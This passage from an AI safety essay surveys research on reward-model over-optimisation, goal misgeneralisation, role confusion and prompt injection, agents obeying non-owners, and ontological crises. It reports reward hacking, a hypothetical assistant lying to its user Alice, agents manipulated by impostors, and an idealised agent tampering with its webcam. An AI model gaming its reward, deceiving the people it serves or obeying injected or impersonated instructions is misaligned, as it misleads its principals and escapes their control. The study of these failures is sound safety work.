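An evaluator who sampled a few dozen answers might never see the third one. The mannequins in the invented rooms were also in the original pool, so a large enough test would have found some. Molecular smiley faces are a worse problem for testing, because no sample of existing things contains any.

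### Reward-model over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers.

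The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is the gold score relative to the starting model, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. A smaller β therefore means that developers can optimise for longer before quality drops, and β shrank as the proxy models grew.

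The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. More training data also improved the proxies, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one and over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given KL distance.

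Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal effects. Independent normal error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because in the formula for that kind of error, the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, so they suspect that the proxy's errors in the earlier experiments depended on quality, and that the features that inflated the proxy score also made answers worse.

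The models in these experiments are now several generations old. The experiments also compared the proxy only with labels from the gold model, a stand-in for human judgement whose labels may differ from what people want. The researchers warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Regularly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work varied the amount of preference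 data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

### When errors in the reward matter

An imperfect reward doesn't always produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a reward model adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks every answer correctly, so the search picks the same winner. Errors matter if they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects for. The paper also describes a prompt change that raised a score for matching the expected reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying its wording, without improving the precision of finding defects.

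Random errors are a harder case. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes an unreliable checker of computer programs by two numbers, the share of correct programs it rejects and the share of wrong programs it accepts. If a checker rejects 20 per cent of correct programs and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, a correct program is still eight times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so training favours correct programs. If the two shares add up to 100 per cent, correct and wrong programs are equally likely to pass, and the checker provides no useful signal. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that noise mainly affects the speed of learning as long as the checker remains informative.

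In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute some of the more optimistic findings. They report that training data described in earlier studies as entirely wrong contained correct answers. After they rechecked the data, models trained on truly incorrect annotations did 8 to 10 per cent worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Real human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent. The earlier findings and these can both be right, because an informative checker is different from a set of wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang's results make it risky to assume that mistakes will average out.

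Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training. They study policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest setting, the score that determines how likely an output y is changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the current probability of producing y and r(y) is its reward. Training therefore strengthens outputs that are both above average and already fairly common.

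An error in the reward is usually harmless if a bad output still scores below average, since training will suppress that output anyway. An error can even help when the best output is rare and a mediocre one is common. An accurate reward first pushes the model towards the mediocre output, where it can stall for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly gives the mediocre output a very low score moves the model directly towards the best one. The most harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one.

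Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training. If a model almost never produces a lookalike, training has little chance to reinforce it. But the proof requires the initial probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. A search that examines every candidate has no such protection, because it can pick a lookalike however rarely the model would have produced it.

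Their theory assumes a single prompt, a simple kind of model and exact knowledge of the gradient. They tested its usefulness by training four language models with 13 reward models each. A measure of accuracy that ignored errors that were probably harmless usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4. Developers still can't reliably tell from a reward model's test results how well it will hold up in training.

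Harmful errors still occur in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward of a model trained on legal reasoning rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The measured KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so staying close to the starting model didn't prevent this drop. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 0.43, and its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

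Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suspect that much of the harm comes from bad answers that the reward model wrongly scores above average, so training reinforces them. Their method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move an answer across the average, and gives less weight to answers that need only a small change. It beat the alternatives in most tests on summarisation and instruction-following, although these tests again used a gold reward model to score the answers.

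### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

A modern image generator asked for a human face normally produces an ordinary one. It includes features such as the nose even though nobody gave it a list of them. Some critics of Yudkowsky's argument take this as evidence that networks can learn complicated categories without missing anything important, and expect that networks can learn human values in much the same way.

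The generator shows that a network can learn what faces are usually like. It produces a face by sampling, which means turning random noise into an image that resembles its training photographs. Searching for the image that a face classifier scores highest is a different task. Early attempts to make pictures by raising a classifier's score produced dreamlike distortions that did not look like photographs.

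Some generators combine the two by using a classifier as a guide. In the basic version, the probability of producing image x is proportional to

p(x) × p(face | x)^w

where p(x) says how typical the image is, p(face | x) is the classifier's confidence that it shows a face, and w sets how strongly the classifier guides the result. When w is 1, a strange image that fools the classifier remains rare because p(x) is tiny. As w grows, the classifier's opinion counts for more and its mistakes become more likely to appear. The invented rooms show the same contrast, since a random draw from the accepted arrangements gave 9 per cent dummies and the search for the cheapest gave nothing else.

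Defenders of the comparison can reply that an AI doesn't have to maximise anything. It could plan the way image generators draw, by sampling plans that are both typical and good. This is a serious option, and *Embedded Agency* also says that typical outputs avoid extremal effects. Conservative concepts, which include only cases close to the examples, rely on a similar idea.

But people will want AI systems to do things that nobody has done, such as curing a disease that has no cure. A good plan for that may look quite unlike past plans, so a generator of typical plans may miss it. Selection can also bring back optimisation pressure, even when every plan comes from such a generator. If a user generates n plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.2 nats for the better of two plans and 8.2 for the best of ten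 thousand.

### Language models that know what a human is

If asked whether a molecular smiley face is a happy person, a language model today will generally answer no, and it can explain why. This counts against part of Yudkowsky's case. He held that the boundary of such a category depends on complicated human values, and that designers would need more than learning from human-labelled examples to convey it. Language models seem to have learned much of that boundary from human writing and ratings. The enormous number of boundaries that fit the data did little to predict which one a network would learn, at least for cases that people can describe in a question.

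A model's correct answer about smiley faces doesn't establish how it will act. A model rewarded for answers that people rate highly will answer correctly whether it cares about people or about ratings. Researchers disagree about whether current training produces systems that aim at the grader's approval.

Developers could use the model's knowledge by making it the classifier. A language model asked "Does this room contain a person?" would reject many mannequins that an older network accepts. But it would still be a fixed judge with some errors, and a system searching against it could raise its score by exploiting them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* observes that evaluators with more reasoning ability aren't necessarily more robust to over-optimisation. To test how robust a particular judge is, a developer could run a search against it and have people inspect the cases it scored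 as most human.

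## Learning to recognise people and principals by the wrong cue

Search exploits existing errors in a system's boundary. Many of those errors begin in training, when two features always occur together and the system learns to respond to the wrong one. Suppose every training conversation of an office assistant contains only one person, who is always its user. The assistant could learn to serve its user or to serve whoever is typing, and both habits earn the same score until a second person joins the conversation.

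### Two rules that fit the same data

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using an assistant that learns to book flights for a customer called Alice. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, with weights fitted to Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to find the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights.

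| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First list | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First list | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second list, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second list | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second list | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| New list | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
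| New list | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights predict Alice's two choices correctly. Each time she took the only direct flight, which happened to leave at night, so her choices show little beyond her dislike of stops. The new list, added here to show the consequence, offers two direct flights. Alice would want the cheap daytime one, but the assistant books the other.

Many rules can fit a neural network's training data. The network's inductive bias helps select one, but Shah and colleagues explain that random effects, such as the starting values of the parameters, do too. A developer who trains the same network twice could get a different rule each time and be unable to tell them apart by their training scores.

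Image recognition has produced examples of this, several of which Shah and colleagues collect. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays predicted it more often for images from hospitals with sicker patients. In a deliberate test, researchers trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it then labelled animals as wolves or huskies by whether there was snow. These cases come from published research, unlike the story about the army's tank detector, which can't be traced.

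An error of this kind counts as goal misgeneralisation when it affects the goal that a system pursues. Shah and colleagues set two conditions. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, by which they mean that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal. They don't require the network to contain an explicit goal or to want anything.

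Specification gaming is a different problem, in which a system scores well on the objective as written without achieving the objective's purpose. Better-written objectives help with that. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective scored every training example correctly, but the system later does badly even by that objective.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) report what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved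 the coin to random places that the agents could reach.

The agents still dodged and jumped well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The layout of the training levels had varied widely, which taught the agents to cope with unfamiliar terrain, but the coin had always been in the same position, so "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same points. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

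The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, and the researchers estimated how often by making the coin invisible. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost identical rewards whether or not it could see the coin. How strongly an agent relies on the wrong cue therefore seems to vary with the details of training.

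The cue can differ even between parts of one agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with two parts, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that predicts future reward. They tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but all 114 times the agent got that far, the actor kept going right and passed through the wall.

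The actor and the critic were trained on the same levels with the same rewards and shared some network layers, but they still learned different wrong cues. An engineer who had inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Similarly, a test of one part of an AI system might find a sound concept of a human being while the part that selects actions relies on something else.

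In another of their experiments, position played no role. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials that remained after they excluded those where the line lay on the only route to the gem. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent's inductive bias favoured colour.

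It can be hard to tell the pursuit of a wrong goal from a simple breakdown. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of a system's path τ. The first is that an agent with some goal produced it, which has probability

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where R ranges over possible rewards and η(R) is how likely each one seemed beforehand. The second is that a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. If the path is more probable on the first explanation and the reward is still low, the system is pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tried this on artificial paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation made it almost certain that there was an agent behind them. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it put the probability at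 about 7 per cent. In complicated environments the calculation quickly becomes too expensive, and it is hard to decide which goals were likely in the first place.

### Following the wrong expert

An agent can also learn the wrong cue for whom to follow. The clearest experiment, reported by Shah and colleagues, uses an agent that another research team had trained to learn by copying others and had not designed to fail.

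The agent has to visit five coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated three-dimensional world, 32 metres on a side and full of obstacles. The order changes at random with every episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. It gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong sphere. In training, the world sometimes contains an expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order and might disappear partway through.

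The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order of the spheres after the expert had gone. It was not rewarded for following itself, since its reward depended only on the spheres it visited. Training also included a separate task of predicting the expert's position relative to the agent, which may have made the expert easier to track.

For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties. Over 100 random seeds, the agent scored far worse than a random policy.

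The agent had the information it needed to stop following its partner, because its inputs included its past reward, which showed every penalty. Shah and colleagues write that an ideal agent would follow the partner to the first two spheres, notice the penalty at the second, then abandon the partner and explore. The real agent never had to learn this. Whenever it had a partner in training, the partner was right, so "follow the expert" and "follow whoever is here" led to the same spheres, and nothing rewarded the agent for checking its partner against its own results.

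The agent's competence made the outcome worse. With the anti-expert, it crossed difficult terrain efficiently to reach the wrong places, and its total reward fell well below zero. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

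The expert isn't quite a principal, since it gives no orders and has no interests for the agent to serve. But the agent relied on it for guidance, as an assistant relies on its user, and identified it by its mere presence, a cue that was reliable only in training. By analogy, an assistant that had only ever met legitimate users might treat anyone in the user's place as legitimate. The analogy is weakened by a difference in what the two systems have learned from. The agent learned everything in one small world where no partner had ever been wrong, whereas a language model has read about many liars, impostors and honest people who were mistaken, so it has at least had the chance to learn that guidance can be bad.

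The team that trained the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to be selective. Shah and colleagues agree that variety helps but warn that developers would have to foresee every kind of variety that matters. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing them.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She nearly always meets her friends in restaurants, so the system learns the goal of booking restaurants, when it should have learned to arrange meetings where she prefers to have them. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The system knows she prefers this but tries to talk her out of it, and finally tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The system has correctly identified Alice as its principal, but it is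 wrong about what serving her involves and treats her explicit objection as an obstacle.

A language model can pick up a wrong cue without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer worked out sums such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. When they then entered 6 + 2, the model responded, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once every value was known, but every sample dialogue opened with questions to the user, and the model followed that pattern.

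### How a language model tells who is speaking

A deployed language model reads one continuous text, in which software has joined the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's request and the output of tools such as web search. Special markers give each part a role, a label for where it came from. Roles matter because a developer's instruction should usually override a conflicting one from a user, and text from a web page shouldn't count as an instruction at all.

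In training, the labels are never the only clue to who is speaking. System messages come first and describe a job. Users' messages come later and tend to be questions or requests, and tool output often looks like a document. A model that identified the speaker by position, subject or writing style would do about as well in training as one that used the labels.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, examined whether models learn role labels or only something that accompanies them. They first tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned to rank developers above users. The system message forbade certain kinds of answer, and the user asked for one. The researchers also added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message. The model should have refused if the sentence was in the user's message, where it had no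 authority, but had good reason to comply if it was in the system message, since it then came from the developer.

The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system message. The original model's rates were 100 per cent and 74 per cent, respectively. Fine-tuning had made the model refuse more often overall and distinguish less between the two sources. A developer who tested it only with sentences in the user's message, as earlier evaluations had done, would have seen a nearly perfect score and might have mistaken it for respect for the developer's authority.

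In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a strict rule, under which the system message always contains the instruction and the user's message is always material to work on, even if it looks like a request. If the instruction is to classify questions and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the correct output is "Hypothetical". The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 2,300 such examples covering 50 instructions. They tested it on a different task, checking passwords, with hostile user messages taken from online games. The table gives the percentage of messages the model handled correctly.

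| Test set | Before training | First training | With swapped examples | First training with a position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

The first round of training helped a good deal, but the model still tended to obey a user who asked for a grammar check, which resembled the jobs that system messages had described in training. Wang and colleagues suspected that it was recognising the developer by the type of task, so they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The outputs stayed largely the same, though they should have changed considerably if the model had relied on the message labels. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, which produced the third column of figures.

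That exposed a second shortcut. Real system messages often open with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction. When Wang and colleagues added such remarks there, the model often followed the user instead. Putting them after the instruction did much less harm. In a simplified test, the first few insertions cut the success rate from 100 per cent to below 50.

Blank filler had a similar effect to the remarks, so their content wasn't the cause. Changing only the position numbers, which tell a model where each token (a fragment of text) comes in the sequence, also had a similar effect. The model was giving special authority to whatever came closest to the start. Once a general remark came first, the model gave the developer's real instruction no more authority than the user's.

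More training data could also weaken this shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expected others to replace it, so they strengthened a signal that does follow the role. If the last token of the system message has position k, the first token of the user's message normally has position k + 1. They gave it position k + 1 + d instead, with d set to 512 for the Llama model, and left the order within each message unchanged. The software adds this gap between the two roles regardless of what the messages contain.

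Compared with ordinary training on the same examples, the gap improved three of the four scores and lowered the other from 90 to 85. On a second model, Gemma-2-9b-it, it raised two scores and left the other two unchanged at 99 and 100 per cent. The swapped examples did at least as well as the gap on every test in the table. Using both together made the model less dependent on nearness to the start and lowered its accuracy on ordinary password checks by only a point or two. Putting extra emphasis on the markers themselves had little effect.

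### Instructions that change places

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how six models released in 2024 handled conflicting system and user instructions. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in English or in French, or in more than 300 words or fewer than 50. For each combination, they put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 cases.

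When the models received a single requirement, they met it between 74.8 and 90.8 per cent of the time. When they received two conflicting requirements, they followed the one in the system message in only 9.6 to 45.8 per cent of cases, averaged over several ways of wording the prompts. Larger models did not always do better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on average than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Telling the models in the system message that they must always follow its requirement usually helped, but the best result was only 63.8 per cent.

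What the models did depended heavily on what each requirement was. Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user's message, with no indication of which mattered more, and calculated a bias score

(A − B) / (A + B)

where A and B are how often the model satisfied each of the two. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 0.5 means that the model chose one requirement three times as often as the other. Many scores were beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other. All six models preferred lower-case letters to capitals and ten or more sentences to fewer than five. With preferences this strong, a developer who happens to ask for what the model tends to do anyway will seem to have authority over it, and the illusion will last until the developer asks for something else.

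The models seldom mentioned that their instructions conflicted, doing so in 0.1 to 20.3 per cent of responses. When GPT-4o did mention a conflict, it followed the user's requirement alone less than 1 per cent of the time, which Geng and colleagues credit to its training in ranking roles. In about half of the responses that mentioned a conflict, though, it satisfied neither requirement. The percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models are old and the tests covered single exchanges and simple formatting.

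Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model failed to identify who gave an instruction, or identified the source correctly but gave the developer no priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and found that models represent who is speaking largely by the style of the text, which outweighs the role label when the two conflict.

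### Agents that obeyed people who didn't own them

Outside simple lab tests, an agent may hear from many people over several channels. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents on the open-source framework OpenClaw, running on either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, control of their own virtual machines and access to a chat server. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes cooperating and sometimes trying to make them fail.

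The study defines an agent's owner as the person who sets it up, controls where it runs and can change or withdraw its permissions. Anyone else who deals with the agent is a non-owner. In some of the eleven main case studies, agents carried out instructions from non-owners without authorisation, and in others they were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. The agents also turned down some attempts at manipulation.

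Twenty researchers trying to break a system will find more faults than ordinary users would. The study doesn't estimate how often agents obey the wrong person, and it doesn't trace these failures to training. An agent might have learned that whoever sends it a polite request is its principal, or it might have no stable rule about ownership. Owners and non-owners wrote to the agents through the same channels, so role labels would be of limited help even to a model that read them perfectly. Shapira and colleagues stress that a displayed identity is not the same as verified authority.

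### The Uber test car

A system can fail to recognise a person without having drifted or picked up a misleading cue. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

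Investigators found that nobody had programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system reclassified the pedestrian several times. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter's account of the crash, adds that the system restarted its tracking with each change, losing the record of movement that would have shown her heading into the car's lane. About 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary obstacle. It dropped the plan moments later, when its laser sensor identified a moving bicycle on a collision course.

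Any designer would have meant the category of pedestrian to include a woman crossing the road. The software made no provision for this common kind of case, and it excluded her without any optimisation pressure or new situation. The wrong-expert agent would have passed every test in its training conditions, but the car's limitation could have been found with a much simpler test, by having somebody walk across the road between crossings.

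The misclassification was also only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and inadequate supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The system was designed not to use emergency braking to soften a collision. It relied on the operator to do that, and Uber had switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking.

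Uber could correct the fault directly once it knew about it. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

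## When the model of the world beneath the category is replaced

Uber's engineers had chosen the car's categories, so they could correct them. A more capable system would revise its own model of the world as it learned, and a goal stated in terms of the old model might then have no clear meaning in the new one.

A system's ontology is the set of kinds of thing that its model of the world contains. Replacing that ontology can cause what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. In that case, the agent still has its formula for scoring outcomes but lacks the inputs the formula needs.

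Programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these keep the same form whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc instead looks for a systematic way to translate the goal. His agents use models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the current state. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

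The agent's goal, U, assigns a value to every state of its old model, O₀, but not to the states of its new model, O₁. De Blanc therefore looks for a map, φ, from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state's value is then the average value of those old states, weighted by probability.

To find φ, he also needs a map ψ in the opposite direction. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. Good maps let each model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatches with the KL divergence D, summed over the columns of each matrix, and chooses φ and ψ to minimise

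Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum covers all the actions. The last two terms follow his explanation in words, because his displayed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a value of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting maps, and the best result was as follows.

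| Square in new model | Square in old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect it to do.

The new middle square has no counterpart in the old model, but this does no harm because the goal concerns a place the agent can recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand in the second square, the same map would have given the middle square a value of 0.503. That number is a by-product of fitting the matrices, and nobody decided that standing there was worth half as much.

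De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true for the ends of the corridor, but the middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

He describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models and would need too much computation for large ones. His search also found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors change or when its models are continuous.

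The method also matches states only by what they predict. If a new model distinguished people from androids that produce the same observations and respond identically to everything the agent does, the formula would provide no basis for valuing the two differently.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's website Arbital explored the same difficulty with unlimited computing power in *Diamond maximizer*. The task is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. This goal is much simpler than human values, so the complexity of those values can't explain the difficulties that remain. Even a definition this short is easy to get wrong. A comment on the page quotes a version with three bonds, which describes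 graphite.

*Ontology identification* first considers giving the task of making diamonds to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. Some of these programs may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program. Rewarding AIXI for seeing diamonds doesn't help either, because it can take control of its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

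A second attempt restricts the agent to modelling universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the agent can measure diamond by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. But the real universe isn't made of indivisible atoms, and when the agent sees evidence of quantum effects, it has no quantum model to adopt. The simplest explanation left to it is that it lives in a classical universe where an enormous computer is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in that imaginary outer universe, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

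A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this "utility rebinding" and reports no known candidate formula for it. The problem could also arise long before a machine discovered any new physics, because a realistic machine would use different models for different jobs and would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before then.

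### Putting "human" in place of "diamond"

A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who thinks of people as indivisible wholes can leave chimpanzees out without much thought. Once the category refers to brain regions and mental abilities, chimpanzees have some of the parts and lack others, so any new definition of a person will include or exclude them.

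If an AI system models the world in terms of cells, an obvious definition of a human is a body made mostly of human cells. This definition excludes an upload (a mind that runs as software), while one based on memory and personality would include it. A person in stasis, whose body is intact but inactive, meets the cell-based definition but not any definition that requires a working brain. A chimera, an animal with cells from two species, may or may not meet the cell-based definition, depending on which organs the system examines.

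A model that describes the world as particles is even harder to use. It may describe everything in a room without marking where a person ends and the air begins. People also exchange matter with their surroundings when they eat and breathe, so a category tied to specific particles would gradually stop matching the people it was meant to cover.

If a system that protects humans has come to identify them by brain activity, it could switch off the equipment that keeps people in stasis without counting this as harm.

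Telling the system to ask its designers whenever it is unsure works only if it can recognise them, and its category of "designer" depends on the same model of the world. *Ontology identification* describes an AI that expects its programmers to be made of carbon atoms and can find only quantum fields. A change of ontology can therefore leave the system unable to identify its principals when it needs to consult them.

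Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that these crises are several problems of unequal difficulty. Some have a bridge law, a rule linking a term in one theory to a term in another. Heat, for example, translates straightforwardly into the motion of molecules. Others involve multiple realisability, in which quite different physical systems can have the same higher-level state, as humans and chimpanzees may both feel pain. "Human" seems to be one of the harder cases, since an upload might share a person's thoughts but have nothing physical in common with her.

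Pärnpuu also reproduces a 2011 table in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked the possible outcomes of a crisis. Armstrong thought an AI that could no longer understand the world at all would pose no danger. He ranked a goal that had picked up a lot of noise as the most dangerous outcome, because people would find the change hard to detect.

### Model splintering

Armstrong later treated ontological crises as part of a wider problem he called model splintering. A concept splinters when a system moves to a new model of the world and the features that used to define the concept no longer determine what it applies to.

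Formally, a model is M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments where the model is valid, and Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In the ideal gas model, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q follows the gas law.

A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, refines the first if it covers at least the same environments and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes each environment that the old model covered from its new description back to its old one, usually by dropping the extra features. If R is a reward defined on the old model, a "refactoring" of it is a reward R* on the new features that satisfies

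R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every environment e* that the old model covered. A reward survives a refinement if all its natural refactorings agree, and splinters if they don't.

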